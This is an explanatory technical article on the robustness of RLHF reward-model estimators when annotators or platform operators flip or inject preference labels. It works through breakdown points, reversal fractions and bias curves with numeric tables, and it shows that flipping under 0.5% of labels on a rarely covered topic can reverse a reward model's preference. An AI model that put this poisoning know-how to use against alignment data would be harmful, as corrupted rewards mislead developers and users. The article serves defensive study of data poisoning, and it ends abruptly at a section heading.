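# Breakdown points of reward model estimators under adversarially chosen preference labels

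## What is a reward model estimated from, and which parts can an attacker change?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores responses to a prompt. Developers of language models train one on human judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and marks the better one. If some of those people lie, or somebody alters their marks afterwards, the reward model's scores will be wrong, and training on them will pass the error to the language model.

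The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make its estimate useless. Statisticians developed the concept for measurements, where a single bad number can be a million times too large. A preference label has only two possible values, which changes both what counts as a useless estimate and how much damage an attacker can do with each label.

### From comparisons to a fitted reward

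A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a one-bit label recording which response the annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, and in it a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

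Turning such bits into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

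The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3, the higher-reward response has a 95% chance. Adding five points to every response's reward changes none of these probabilities, so the absolute level of the reward can't be determined from comparisons. The model also assumes that people's preferences fit a single consistent order. Fang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when preferences are cyclic, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a bad fit doesn't prove that there was an attack.

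Now suppose the reward is linear, r = θ·φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response together (the features) and θ holds the weights to learn. The reward gap is then θ·x, where x, the difference feature, is the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. Write y = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and y = 0 otherwise. The probability that y = 1 is σ(θ·x), which is exactly logistic regression on difference features. It has no intercept, because an intercept would give a response a head start merely for coming first. (Sports statisticians do add such a term, for home advantage.)

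To fit θ, one minimises the log-loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the label the annotator gave:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ].

The θ that makes L smallest is the maximum likelihood estimate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the gradient, which in this notation is

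∇L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ (y − σ(θ·x)) x.

Each comparison adds its difference feature x to the gradient of the log-likelihood, multiplied by the label y minus the predicted probability σ(θ·x). This multiplier never exceeds 1 in absolute value. At the estimate θ̂ the gradient is zero, so Σ y x = Σ σ(θ̂·x) x. The labels appear only in the sum on the left, so an attacker who changes labels must change that sum to change θ̂.

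Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, changing a label from 1 to 0 adds θ·x/n to the loss, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts the same amount. Both changes are linear in θ, so an attacker who only flips labels can change the loss's gradient but not its curvature at any θ. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same fact for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, too, one flip shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current parameters. A defender can therefore compute how large a shift each possible flip would cause before any training.

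Neural reward models fit this picture only partly. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The last hidden layer's output then serves as φ (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues), and the new layer's weights are θ. The equations above would apply unchanged if training altered only the new layer, but it usually alters the features too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, but hold φ fixed to keep their analysis tractable. When they do allow nonlinear rewards, their error bound includes a term that no amount of data removes, even with honest labels. The theorems on corrupted preferences mostly assume fixed features as well, so experiments are needed to test whether their results hold for a fully trained network.

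One small example is enough to compare attacks. Take many comparisons of one kind, all with the same difference feature and a true reward gap of 1. Honest annotators pick the better response with probability σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731. Out of 1,000 honest labels, about 731 favour the better response and 269 favour the worse. The condition for the maximum likelihood estimate reduces to σ(fitted gap) = p, where p is the share of labels favouring the better response, so

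fitted gap = log(p/(1 − p)).

If one response wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons with another, the Bradley-Terry model estimates a reward gap of 1 between them. That estimate depends on the 269 losses as much as on the 731 wins. Because more than a quarter of the honest labels favor the lower-reward response, a malicious label looks like ordinary disagreement, and inspecting labels one by one will not find it.

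### What an attacker may touch

Annotators write the labels, so a dishonest annotator can write false ones. The operator of a training service can also change the labels later. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) simulates this by flipping labels on comparisons that involve hate speech.

Theorists describe an attacker by what they can see and what they can change. The malicious fraction ε, the share of comparisons the attacker controls, also matters.

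The weakest standard attacker is the one in Huber's model, also called mixture contamination. The data come from (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this attacker oblivious because it chooses Q before seeing the honest sample and can only add data. Here ε is the probability that a sample is corrupted, so the number of corrupted samples is random (*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, 2026). With ε = 0.25 and 1,000 comparisons, the attacker controls 250 on average and usually between 223 and 277.

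Diakonikolas and Kane work with a stronger attacker, who inspects the honest sample and then replaces up to εn of its n points with arbitrary ones, which is called replacement contamination. An attacker between these two in strength may shift the honest distribution by up to ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε. That attacker can remove honest data as well as add to it, but does not see the sample.

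In preference data, an "arbitrary point" includes the text. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the attacker to modify the label, the features of the two responses or both, in up to εN of N comparisons. Controlling the responses helps the attacker considerably. A flipped label pulls the estimate along the comparison's existing feature difference x, whereas an attacker who supplies the responses can also influence x, and can aim for a long one in a direction that honest comparisons seldom cover. Zhu and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues both cap the length of feature vectors, which bounds the pull of any one planted pair. Real attackers are also limited to writing text, from which the network computes the features.

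In label-only corruption, the attacker can change the preference labels but not the responses. In the version of Yang and colleagues, the attacker selects at most K of the N comparisons and swaps winner and loser, so ε = K/N. The defender knows an upper bound on K but not which comparisons the attacker chose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such an attacker can use only the pairs already in the dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also distinguishes flipping labels from the stronger option of injecting or replacing whole comparisons.

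*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies a sequential version, in which comparisons arrive one at a time and the attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it. The total number of flips must stay within a fixed budget in every run, not just on average. The learner receives only one label per comparison, so it cannot detect a flip by asking for the same label again.

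An attacker who controls whole annotators can add malicious labels in blocks. ε is still the share of comparisons that are malicious, which can differ widely from the share of annotators who are. For example, if 95 honest annotators label 100 pairs each and five malicious ones label 400 each, then 5% of the annotators contribute 2,000 of the 11,500 labels, so ε is 17.4% when malicious labels are counted as additions. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences between annotators, which is to multiply the reward gap by a reliability β. An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a large β nearly always picks the better response. A negative β would describe someone who mostly picks the worse one. But an attacker need not behave like any fixed β. One who labels honestly on most prompts and lies about a single topic will look reliable on average.

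The names of these models can be misleading. Mandal and colleagues call their model "Huber contamination", but their attacker inspects the data and then rewrites a fraction of it, which is replacement. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses Huber's name for an attacker who replaces the rewards and next states in an ε fraction of the data. A guarantee against true mixture contamination is weaker than one against replacement at the same ε, so comparing two papers' numbers requires checking which definition each one uses.

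### The same ε, three amounts of damage

The running example shows how much weaker it is. The final dataset is fixed at 1,000 labels, of which 250 are malicious, so ε = 0.25 under either way of counting.

If the attacker adds 250 labels to 750 honest ones, about 548 of the honest labels (73.1%) favour the better response, and all 250 malicious labels favour the worse one. The fitted gap is log(548/452) = 0.19, which is small but has the right sign. If the attacker instead flips 250 labels in a dataset of 1,000 honest ones, the number favouring the better response falls from 731 to 481, and the other 519 favour the worse one. The fitted gap is then −0.08, so the reward model ranks the worse response higher.

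| Share of the 1,000 labels affected | Fitted gap, random flips | Fitted gap, attacker adds labels | Fitted gap, attacker flips chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.19 | −0.08 |

The two attacks differ in which honest labels they displace. Malicious additions dilute right and wrong honest labels in equal proportion, while the flipping attacker changes only labels that were right. If that attacker had to choose 250 comparisons blindly and mark them all for the worse response, the expected result would be 548 to 452, the same as with additions.

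In classical statistics this distinction hardly matters. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, counts k points added to N as a fraction k/(N + k) and k points replaced as k/N. For the median and several other estimators, the breakdown points under the two counts converge to the same limit as the sample grows, so comparing one estimator's figure under addition with another's under replacement does little harm in large samples. The basic version of the proof covers estimators for which it makes no difference which honest points the attacker removes. For preference labels it makes a large difference, as the table shows, so the result does not justify such comparisons for them.

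Random labelling error, shown in the table's second column, is milder than either attack. If annotators mislabel pairs at rate ρ regardless of which response is better, the share favouring the better response falls from p to p − ρ(2p − 1). That share stays above one half for every ρ below one half, so random errors shrink the fitted gap here but never reverse it. Experiments with neural models are consistent with this result. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping labels reduced a reward model's accuracy to chance only when the swap rate reached 50%. The noisy share of preference datasets may exceed 20%, according to *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025). A method that tolerates 20% random noise may still fail against a much smaller number of labels chosen by an attacker.

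How much smaller depends on the rest of the data. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the running example are part of a dataset of 10,000, and the other 9,000 contain no information about this direction of the reward. Random errors at a rate of 2.5% would affect about 25 of the 1,000. An attacker who flips 2.5% of the whole dataset can make all 250 flips among those 1,000, which gives the −0.08 in the bottom row.

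## What does breakdown mean when every label is a choice between two answers?

A fitted gap of −0.08 ranks the worse response first. This is not a breakdown under the classical definition, which requires that an attacker can make the estimate arbitrarily large in magnitude.

### The classical definition

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and revised it in a 1971 paper. The thesis used a linear approximation to the effect of bad data, and readers needed a rough idea of the range over which it was reliable. Hampel (2005) recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that the simplest indication was the distance to the nearest "pole", the amount of contamination at which the estimate becomes infinite.

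Hampel's version assumes unlimited data. Donoho and Huber's version of 1983 works on a finite sample. Let T(X) be the estimate from a sample X of n points, and let an attacker replace k of the points with anything at all, giving X′. Then

breakdown point = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over every way of replacing k points.

The mean of the five measurements 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8 is 1.52. If the attacker replaces the 1.3 with a million, the mean becomes about 200,001, and a larger number would push it further. One bad point is enough, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1/5 here and 1/n in general. The median starts at 1.5. Replacing the 1.3 with a million moves it to 1.6, and replacing the 1.4 as well moves it to 1.8. The median becomes a million only after a third replacement, so its breakdown point is 3/5. *Robustness of deepest projection regression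 functional* (2018) gives the median's breakdown point for a sample of size n as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, which tends to one half as n grows.

This definition uses infinity only as a marker of breakdown. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, points out that an attacker who controls three of the five points can set the median to any value, not just a huge one.

### Why location estimates stop at one half

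An estimate of location should be equivariant, meaning that if every measurement goes up by s, the estimate goes up by s too. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove that every estimator with this property has a breakdown point of at most 1/2 when data are unlimited, so none has a higher breakdown point than the median.

The idea of the proof fits in six numbers. Suppose the honest sample is 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, and the attacker can replace the last three. Two of the options are

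A: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + s, 1.5 + s, 1.8 + s

B: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 − s, 1.5 − s, 1.8 − s.

Sample A is sample B with s added to every number, so an equivariant estimator's results on the two samples differ by s. At least one of those results is therefore s/2 or more away from its estimate on the uncorrupted data. The attacker can make s arbitrarily large, so the estimator breaks down.

Davies and Gather's theorem also covers other symmetries. The general bound is (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the data that a suitable transformation can leave unchanged. A transformation is suitable if repeating it moves every estimate arbitrarily far from where it started. A shift moves every data point, so for location estimators Δ = 0 and the bound is 1/2.

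People often justify one half more loosely, by saying that nobody can tell good data from bad once the bad are in the majority. Tyler (2005), in another *Discussion* of the same paper, agrees with Davies and Gather that this argument seems meaningful only when it rests on a symmetry. Without equivariance, it is easy to get a breakdown point above one half by clipping any estimate to lie between −n and n. The clipped estimate can never become infinite, so its breakdown point is 1. Xuming He (2005), in a third *Discussion*, says this is legitimate mathematics but violates the spirit of the definition.

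### What goes wrong with two-way labels

Logistic regression has symmetries too. Swapping every label turns θ into −θ, and rescaling or mixing the features changes θ to match. But all of these leave θ = 0 unchanged, however often they are repeated, so none of them can move every estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather's theorem therefore gives no upper limit on the breakdown point for logistic regression, and estimators with absurdly high breakdown points are easy to find.

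The estimator that ignores the data and always returns θ = 0 respects the symmetries, and its breakdown point is 1 because its output never changes. As a reward model, it would give every response the same score.

Anyone who thinks a constant shouldn't count can have Davies and Gather's other example, which does learn from data. It minimises the average of

(y − σ(θ·x))² + λ(θ·x)²,

where λ is a small positive number. (Their version includes an intercept.) The second term is a penalty on large fitted gaps. With k features in general position, the estimate stays bounded as long as k + 1 honest points survive, which gives a breakdown point of 1 − k/n. For 10 features and 1,000 comparisons that is 99%.

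In theory, this estimator is even safer under label-only corruption, but an attacker can still reverse its ranking. At θ = 0 the first term equals 1/4 whatever the labels are, so the penalty at the minimum cannot exceed 1/4. If λ = 0.01, the fitted gap in the running example stays between −5 and 5 even when the attacker chooses all 1,000 labels. However, the gap turns negative as soon as most labels favour the worse response, which takes 232 flips. Werner proves that a penalty that grows without limit in θ keeps ranking estimates finite under any contamination, so a finite estimate is not evidence of robustness.

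Statisticians still use the classical definition for discrete data. For example, *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) derives lower bounds on Hampel's breakdown point for binomial and Poisson models. Such bounds rule out infinite coefficients, but they don't establish whether the reward model will still prefer the right response.

### Explosion and implosion

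Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, distinguish two kinds of failure in logistic regression. The coefficient vector explodes if its length goes to infinity, which drives the fitted probabilities to 0 or 1. It implodes if its length goes to zero, so the features no longer affect the prediction.

Explosion is a poor sign that a reward model has failed. In the running example, an attacker who flips all 269 honest labels that favour the worse response makes the labels unanimous, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap becomes infinite. This attack requires a malicious fraction of 26.9%, and the resulting reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but with far too much confidence. Explosion is also useless for comparing estimators when the attacker replaces points, because the number of replacements needed depends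 only on the sample and is the same for every sensible estimator, according to a 1994 result by Christmann that Croux and colleagues cite.

Statisticians disagree about whether implosion counts as breakdown. Genton and Lucas (2005), in their *Discussion* of Davies and Gather, think it does, because an estimate that ends up at zero whatever the honest data were no longer conveys information about them. Davies and Gather reply in their *Rejoinder* (2005) that a fixed answer need not be a disaster. If the law required a German life insurer to assume that men live to 75, the insurer would notice the effect, but an assumption of 65 would ruin it, because 65 is much further from how long men live.

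Genton and Lucas's view of breakdown suits reward models better, because a model that scores all responses alike is useless, whatever its distance from the truth. Neural networks may also fail by giving biased scores instead of uniform ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, when reward models were trained with half the labels swapped at random, their scores still correlated with response length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

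But an attacker can do great harm without causing either failure. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the estimate is (1, −1), the estimate has the right length but reverses every comparison decided by the second feature.

### Wrong directions and wrong orders

Rankings depend on the direction of θ, not its length, so one could measure the angle between the estimate and the true θ. *Assessing robustness of classification using an angular breakdown point* (Zhao, Yu and Liu, 2018) does this for classifiers. Under its definition, an estimator breaks down when an attacker can turn it by 90 degrees or more. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also scores methods by angle, because the preference direction determines every ranking.

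The angle between the true and estimated weights does not alone determine how many rankings are wrong. Werner gives an example with three items described by (5, 0.2), (6, 0.3) and (1, 0.1). The true weights (0.1, 2) and the estimate (0.2, −1) are more than 90 degrees apart, yet both put the items in the same order. Conversely, changing the weights from (10, 1) to (10, −1) rotates them by only about 11 degrees but reverses every comparison between responses that differ only in the second feature, which could be whether a response is dangerous.

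Werner proposes the order-inversal breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can reverse the sign of every non-zero weight. Werner rightly argues that an inverted ranking is worse than random guessing, but the standard is too strict for reward models because an attacker may want to reverse only one topic. Reversing every sign also doesn't guarantee an inverted order, as Werner acknowledges. With true weights (1, 1) and estimate (−1, −0.1), a difference feature of (−1, 2) has a true gap of 1 and a fitted gap of 0.8, so the two answers keep their order. Werner also shows that no set of outliers can force a complete inversion when there are at least as many features as data points. This is not a reason to trust the model, since the result holds even if the attacker replaces the whole dataset.

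For a single feature and a loss that counts misranked pairs, Werner's order-inversal breakdown point tends to 1 − √0.5, or about 29.3%. This is a fraction of items, and each corrupted item spoils every pair it belongs to, so corrupting 29.3% of the items is enough to control half of the pairs. In preference data the attacker controls comparisons one at a time, so comparing this figure with breakdown points for preference data needs care.

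A more flexible definition comes from work on combining rankings. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use a breakdown function, which gives for each δ the smallest malicious fraction that can move the result by at least δ:

ε*(δ) = inf{ ε > 0 : sup d(T(P), T(Q)) ≥ δ },

where Q ranges over distributions within total variation ε of the honest P. For d they take the share of item pairs on which two rankings disagree. It cannot exceed 1, so asking for an infinite shift would be pointless, and they argue that one has to look at the whole function. In one of their examples with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny consensus (the ranking with the least average disagreement with the data). In another, nearly all voters hold one of two rankings that differ in a single adjacent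 pair. A tiny attack can swap that pair, though larger changes are expensive.

The breakdown function detects partial damage, which Werner's definition misses. The function's weakness is that it weights all pairs equally, so a swap between two equally good jokes counts as much as a swap between a refusal and instructions for a poison.

### When the preference reverses

A developer usually wants to know about particular pairs, and breakdown is simple to define for these. The reversal fraction for a difference feature x is the smallest malicious fraction that can make θ̂·x and θ·x take opposite signs. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017), following Capéraà and Garralda, similarly defines the breakdown value of a correlation as the least contamination that makes perfectly correlated variables look negatively correlated.

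In the running example the maximum likelihood estimate reverses when the share of labels favouring the better response drops below one half. Under label-only corruption, with the attacker of Yang and colleagues, each flip takes one label from that share, which starts at 0.731. The reversal fraction solves

0.731 − ε = 0.5, so ε = 23.1%.

Under mixture contamination the honest labels make up a share 1 − ε of the data, and the worst Q marks every comparison for the worse response. Then

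(1 − ε) · 0.731 = 0.5, so ε = 31.6%.

At 31.6% contamination, the data look exactly like uncontaminated data about two equally good responses. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) uses such fractions, at which a false model fits the contaminated data perfectly, to derive a lower bound on how far an attacker can shift an estimate.

For a true gap g > 0, the reversal fractions are σ(g) − 1/2 for flips and (1 − e^(−g))/2 for mixture contamination. A gap of 3 gives 45.3% and 47.5%, and a gap of 0.1 gives 2.5% and 4.8%. Both fractions approach one half as the gap grows. For small gaps, an attacker who flips labels needs about half as many as one who adds them.

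All these figures are shares of the comparisons that bear on the pair. If those comparisons make up a tenth of the dataset, 23.1% of them is 2.31% of the dataset. A reversal fraction therefore depends on the pair, the dataset and the attack model.

Davies and Gather's rejoinder raises an objection that applies here. They moved 14 of 20 points one at a time until a rank correlation had risen from −0.332 to 1, and at no step did they see anything they would call a breakdown. The median, by contrast, can stay near 0 after nine of 20 points have moved and jump to about 100 after the tenth. The fitted gap in the running example changes gradually, like the correlation, and is about 0.004, 0 and −0.004 after 230, 231 and 232 flips. But the choice between the two responses, which is what a reward model is for, changes abruptly.

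Their other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is about directions in the data that are nearly tied. The smallest perturbation can swap two such directions, and they see no point in calling this breakdown. Similarly, a pair with a true gap of 0.01 has a reversal fraction of 0.25%, but hardly anybody would mind if it reversed. Reporting the gap along with the fraction solves this problem.

### How far the estimate moves before that

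Flipping 20% of the labels does not reverse the running example, but it shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.12. The bias curve shows such losses by plotting the largest shift an attacker can cause at each ε, assuming unlimited data. Hampel defined the curve in the 1968 thesis, without naming it, just before defining the breakdown point.

The median of normally distributed data has an especially simple curve under mixture contamination. The attacker does best to put all the bad points far out on one side. The median m then satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ is the normal distribution function, which yields the formula in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025):

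maximum bias = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The worst shift is 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.43 at 25% and 0.97 at 40%, and it becomes infinite at 50%. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the breakdown point as the ε at which the bias curve becomes infinite. A bias curve gives the worst shift for each ε, and a breakdown function gives the smallest ε that can cause each shift, so the two hold the same information. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) also lets the user choose the shift that counts as failure, and includes Donoho and Huber's definition as a special case.

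With preference labels the attacker can push the gap either way, and the two directions need separate columns. For the running example the shifts are:

| Malicious fraction | Flips against the better response | Flips in its favour | Additions against the better response | Additions in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.24 | +0.27 | −0.18 | +0.07 |
| 10% | −0.46 | +0.59 | −0.35 | +0.14 |
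| 20% | −0.88 | +1.60 | −0.66 | +0.29 |
| 25% | −1.08 | +2.95 | −0.81 | +0.38 |

For small ε, a straight line closely approximates the exact curve. Each percentage point of flips shifts the gap by about 0.01/(0.731 × 0.269) = 0.0509. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such lines are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. If we use the reversal fraction instead of the breakdown point, the line overstates the downward shift by 6% at a quarter of that fraction and by 11% at half.

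Results from trained networks show why the reversal fraction is not enough on its own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the average margin between chosen and rejected responses fell to half its clean value when 16.3% of labels were randomly swapped in the case of DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model, and 32.6% in the case of the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy did not reach chance until 50% of labels were swapped, so checking only for wrong rankings would have missed much of the loss in margin.

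Interpreting the bias curve also requires knowing which pairs the reward model has to rank. A downward shift of 0.88 reverses a pair with a gap of 0.5 but leaves a pair with a gap of 3 in the right order.

Even an upward shift in one weight can reverse a preference between responses that differ in more than one feature. Suppose a reward has two features, politeness with a true weight of 1 and accuracy with a true weight of 1.5, and annotators compare responses that differ by one unit in only one of them. An attacker flips 10% of the politeness comparisons, always in favour of the politer response, which is the better one. The fitted weight on politeness rises to 1.59, while the weight on accuracy stays at 1.5, so the reward model still ranks both kinds of pair correctly. But when one response is one unit politer and one unit less accurate than another, the model now scores it higher, although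 its true reward is 0.5 lower.

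## How much corruption defeats every method?

In the running example, maximum likelihood reverses its preference once an attacker flips more than 23.1% of the labels, and no other estimator would tolerate more. If the true reward gap is 1, honest labels favour the first response 73.1% of the time, and if the gap is −1, they favour it 26.9% of the time. An attacker can bring either figure to 50% by flipping 23.1% of all labels. The two cases then produce identical data, so an estimator that treats the two responses alike can only return a tie. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because those will split evenly too. With a few more flips, the labels match honest labels for a pair with the opposite true order, so any method that ranks pairs correctly from honest data will get this pair wrong.

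### Two rewards that produce the same data

The argument works for any two rewards, given a measure of how far apart their label distributions are. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event B:

TV(P, Q) = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)|.

For a single label the only event that matters is that the first response wins, so the distance between the two worlds above is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. If annotators see many kinds of comparison, and the mix of difference features x is the same in both worlds, the distance is an average over x:

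TV = E|σ(θ₁·x) − σ(θ₂·x)|.

Suppose this distance is at most 2ε. For each x, the attacker aims for the probability halfway between σ(θ₁·x) and σ(θ₂·x). Starting from either world, that takes flips on at most a fraction ε of all comparisons. (In a finite sample the number needed fluctuates around its average, but the fluctuation becomes negligible as the sample grows.) Both worlds now generate the same data. Whatever estimate θ̂ comes out,

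‖θ̂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ̂ − θ₂‖ ≥ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

so at least one of the two errors is half the distance between the rewards or more. An estimator may happen to favour the true reward in one world, but in at least one of the two its error is this large at least half the time. The argument makes no use of the sample size or of how much computation the estimator does.

An attacker who can only add data needs a larger share. Under mixture contamination, the attacker can make two honest distributions indistinguishable when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) explain in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. Under each distribution, the attacker adds the kinds of data that are more common under the other. Setting ε/(1 − ε) = 0.462 gives ε = 31.6%, the reversal fraction for additions.

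*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) examines how much the choice of attacker matters when deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. An attacker who may shift the distribution by ε in total variation is no harder to resist, up to a constant factor in the sample size, than one who may add a fraction 2ε, and the 2 cannot be lowered in general. Preference labels come close to that factor of 2 when the gap is small. An attacker gains very little by seeing the sample before corrupting it. For some pairs of distributions, however, a test designed for one malicious fraction fails completely at a very slightly higher one, which is a problem for a defender who has to guess ε.

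### An unavoidable error of about 5ε

To put a number on the limit, let the difference features be standard Gaussian, meaning that every coordinate of x is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let both rewards be close to zero. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so

σ(θ₁·x) − σ(θ₂·x) ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂)·x / 4.

If D is the distance ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, then (θ₁ − θ₂)·x is normal with standard deviation D and average absolute value D√(2/π), or about 0.8D. The total variation distance is therefore about 0.2D. It reaches 2ε when D is about 10ε, so the error, which is half of D, is about 5ε.

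At ε = 5% the limit is 0.25. The two rewards could have weights of 0.25 and −0.25 on one feature, and zero on the rest. People prefer a response with one more unit of that feature 56% of the time in one world and 44% in the other. After the attacker changes 5% of the labels, nobody can tell whether people like or dislike the feature. The curvature of σ makes the limit slightly larger than the linear approximation, 0.253 at 5% and about 0.52 at 10%. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, since the attacker only needs one direction.

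An attacker can distort the estimated size of a large reward gap more than that of a small one, although reversing the sign of a large gap takes more flips. If all comparisons have the same gap g, the unavoidable error for small ε is ε divided by the slope of σ at g, which is 4ε near a gap of 0, 5.1ε at 1 and 22ε at 3.

The factor 5.1 is also the initial slope of maximum likelihood's bias curve in the running example, so no estimator improves on maximum likelihood for small ε when all comparisons are of one kind. A better estimator needs different kinds of comparisons, so that it can check some against others.

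Chen and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this type. Up to constants, the worst-case error is at least the larger of two terms. The first is the error without contamination, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the largest distance between two parameters whose distributions lie within ε/(1 − ε) of each other, which does not depend on the amount of data. For the mean of a normal distribution in p dimensions, estimated from n samples, the terms for the squared error are p/n and ε². At ε = 5% they are equal when n = 400p, and collecting much more data than that gains little. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound of order ε for logistic regression when only the labels are corrupted. It also proves that an estimator can come within logarithmic factors of this bound when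 ε is small and very long feature vectors are rare.

With unlimited data, an estimator can keep the error within twice the lower bound by returning the reward whose honest distribution is nearest in total variation to the observed distribution. The true reward's honest distribution is within ε of the observed one, so the chosen reward's is too, and the two are within 2ε of each other. The error is therefore at most D, the largest distance between two rewards whose honest distributions are that close, while the lower bound is D/2. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) develops estimators of this kind for finite samples. These estimators must use a weaker distance than total variation or a larger set of candidate distributions, because the total variation distance between a continuous distribution and a sample from it does not shrink as the sample grows.

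### Rare features

The Gaussian example assumes that the data cover every direction equally well, but in real preference data some features vary in only a few comparisons. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and that in 2,000 of them the two responses differ only in whether they contain a medical dosage. If the true reward gap is 1, about 1,462 honest labels favour the better response and 538 favour the worse one. Flipping 462 of the 1,462 labels produces a tie, so an attacker can put the worse response ahead by flipping 463, or 0.46% of the labels in the dataset.

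The other 98,000 comparisons give no information about the feature's weight, which cancels out because the feature has the same value for both answers. Any method that treats the two answers alike can therefore use only the 2,000 labels to estimate that weight. An attacker who adds comparisons instead of changing existing ones needs 924, or 0.92% of the enlarged dataset.

In general, the reversal fraction for flips shrinks in proportion to the share of comparisons that involve the feature:

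| Share of comparisons involving the feature | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.2% | 23.1% | 45.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.46% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.023% | 0.045% |

Errors grow in the same way well before anything reverses. If the feature appears in 2% of comparisons, an attacker who corrupts 0.1% of the labels can force an error of 0.25 in its weight. In the Gaussian example, the attacker needed 5% of the labels to force the same error. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* identifies the same danger when comparisons arrive one at a time, because a corrupted label can have a large influence if its difference feature points in a poorly estimated direction.

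A claim that a method "tolerates 5% corruption" therefore means little without a statement about coverage. A developer who worries about a particular topic can collect more comparisons on it, so that an attacker has to flip more labels. Doubling the 2,000 comparisons would raise the number of flips required from 462 to 924.

### Comparisons as a graph

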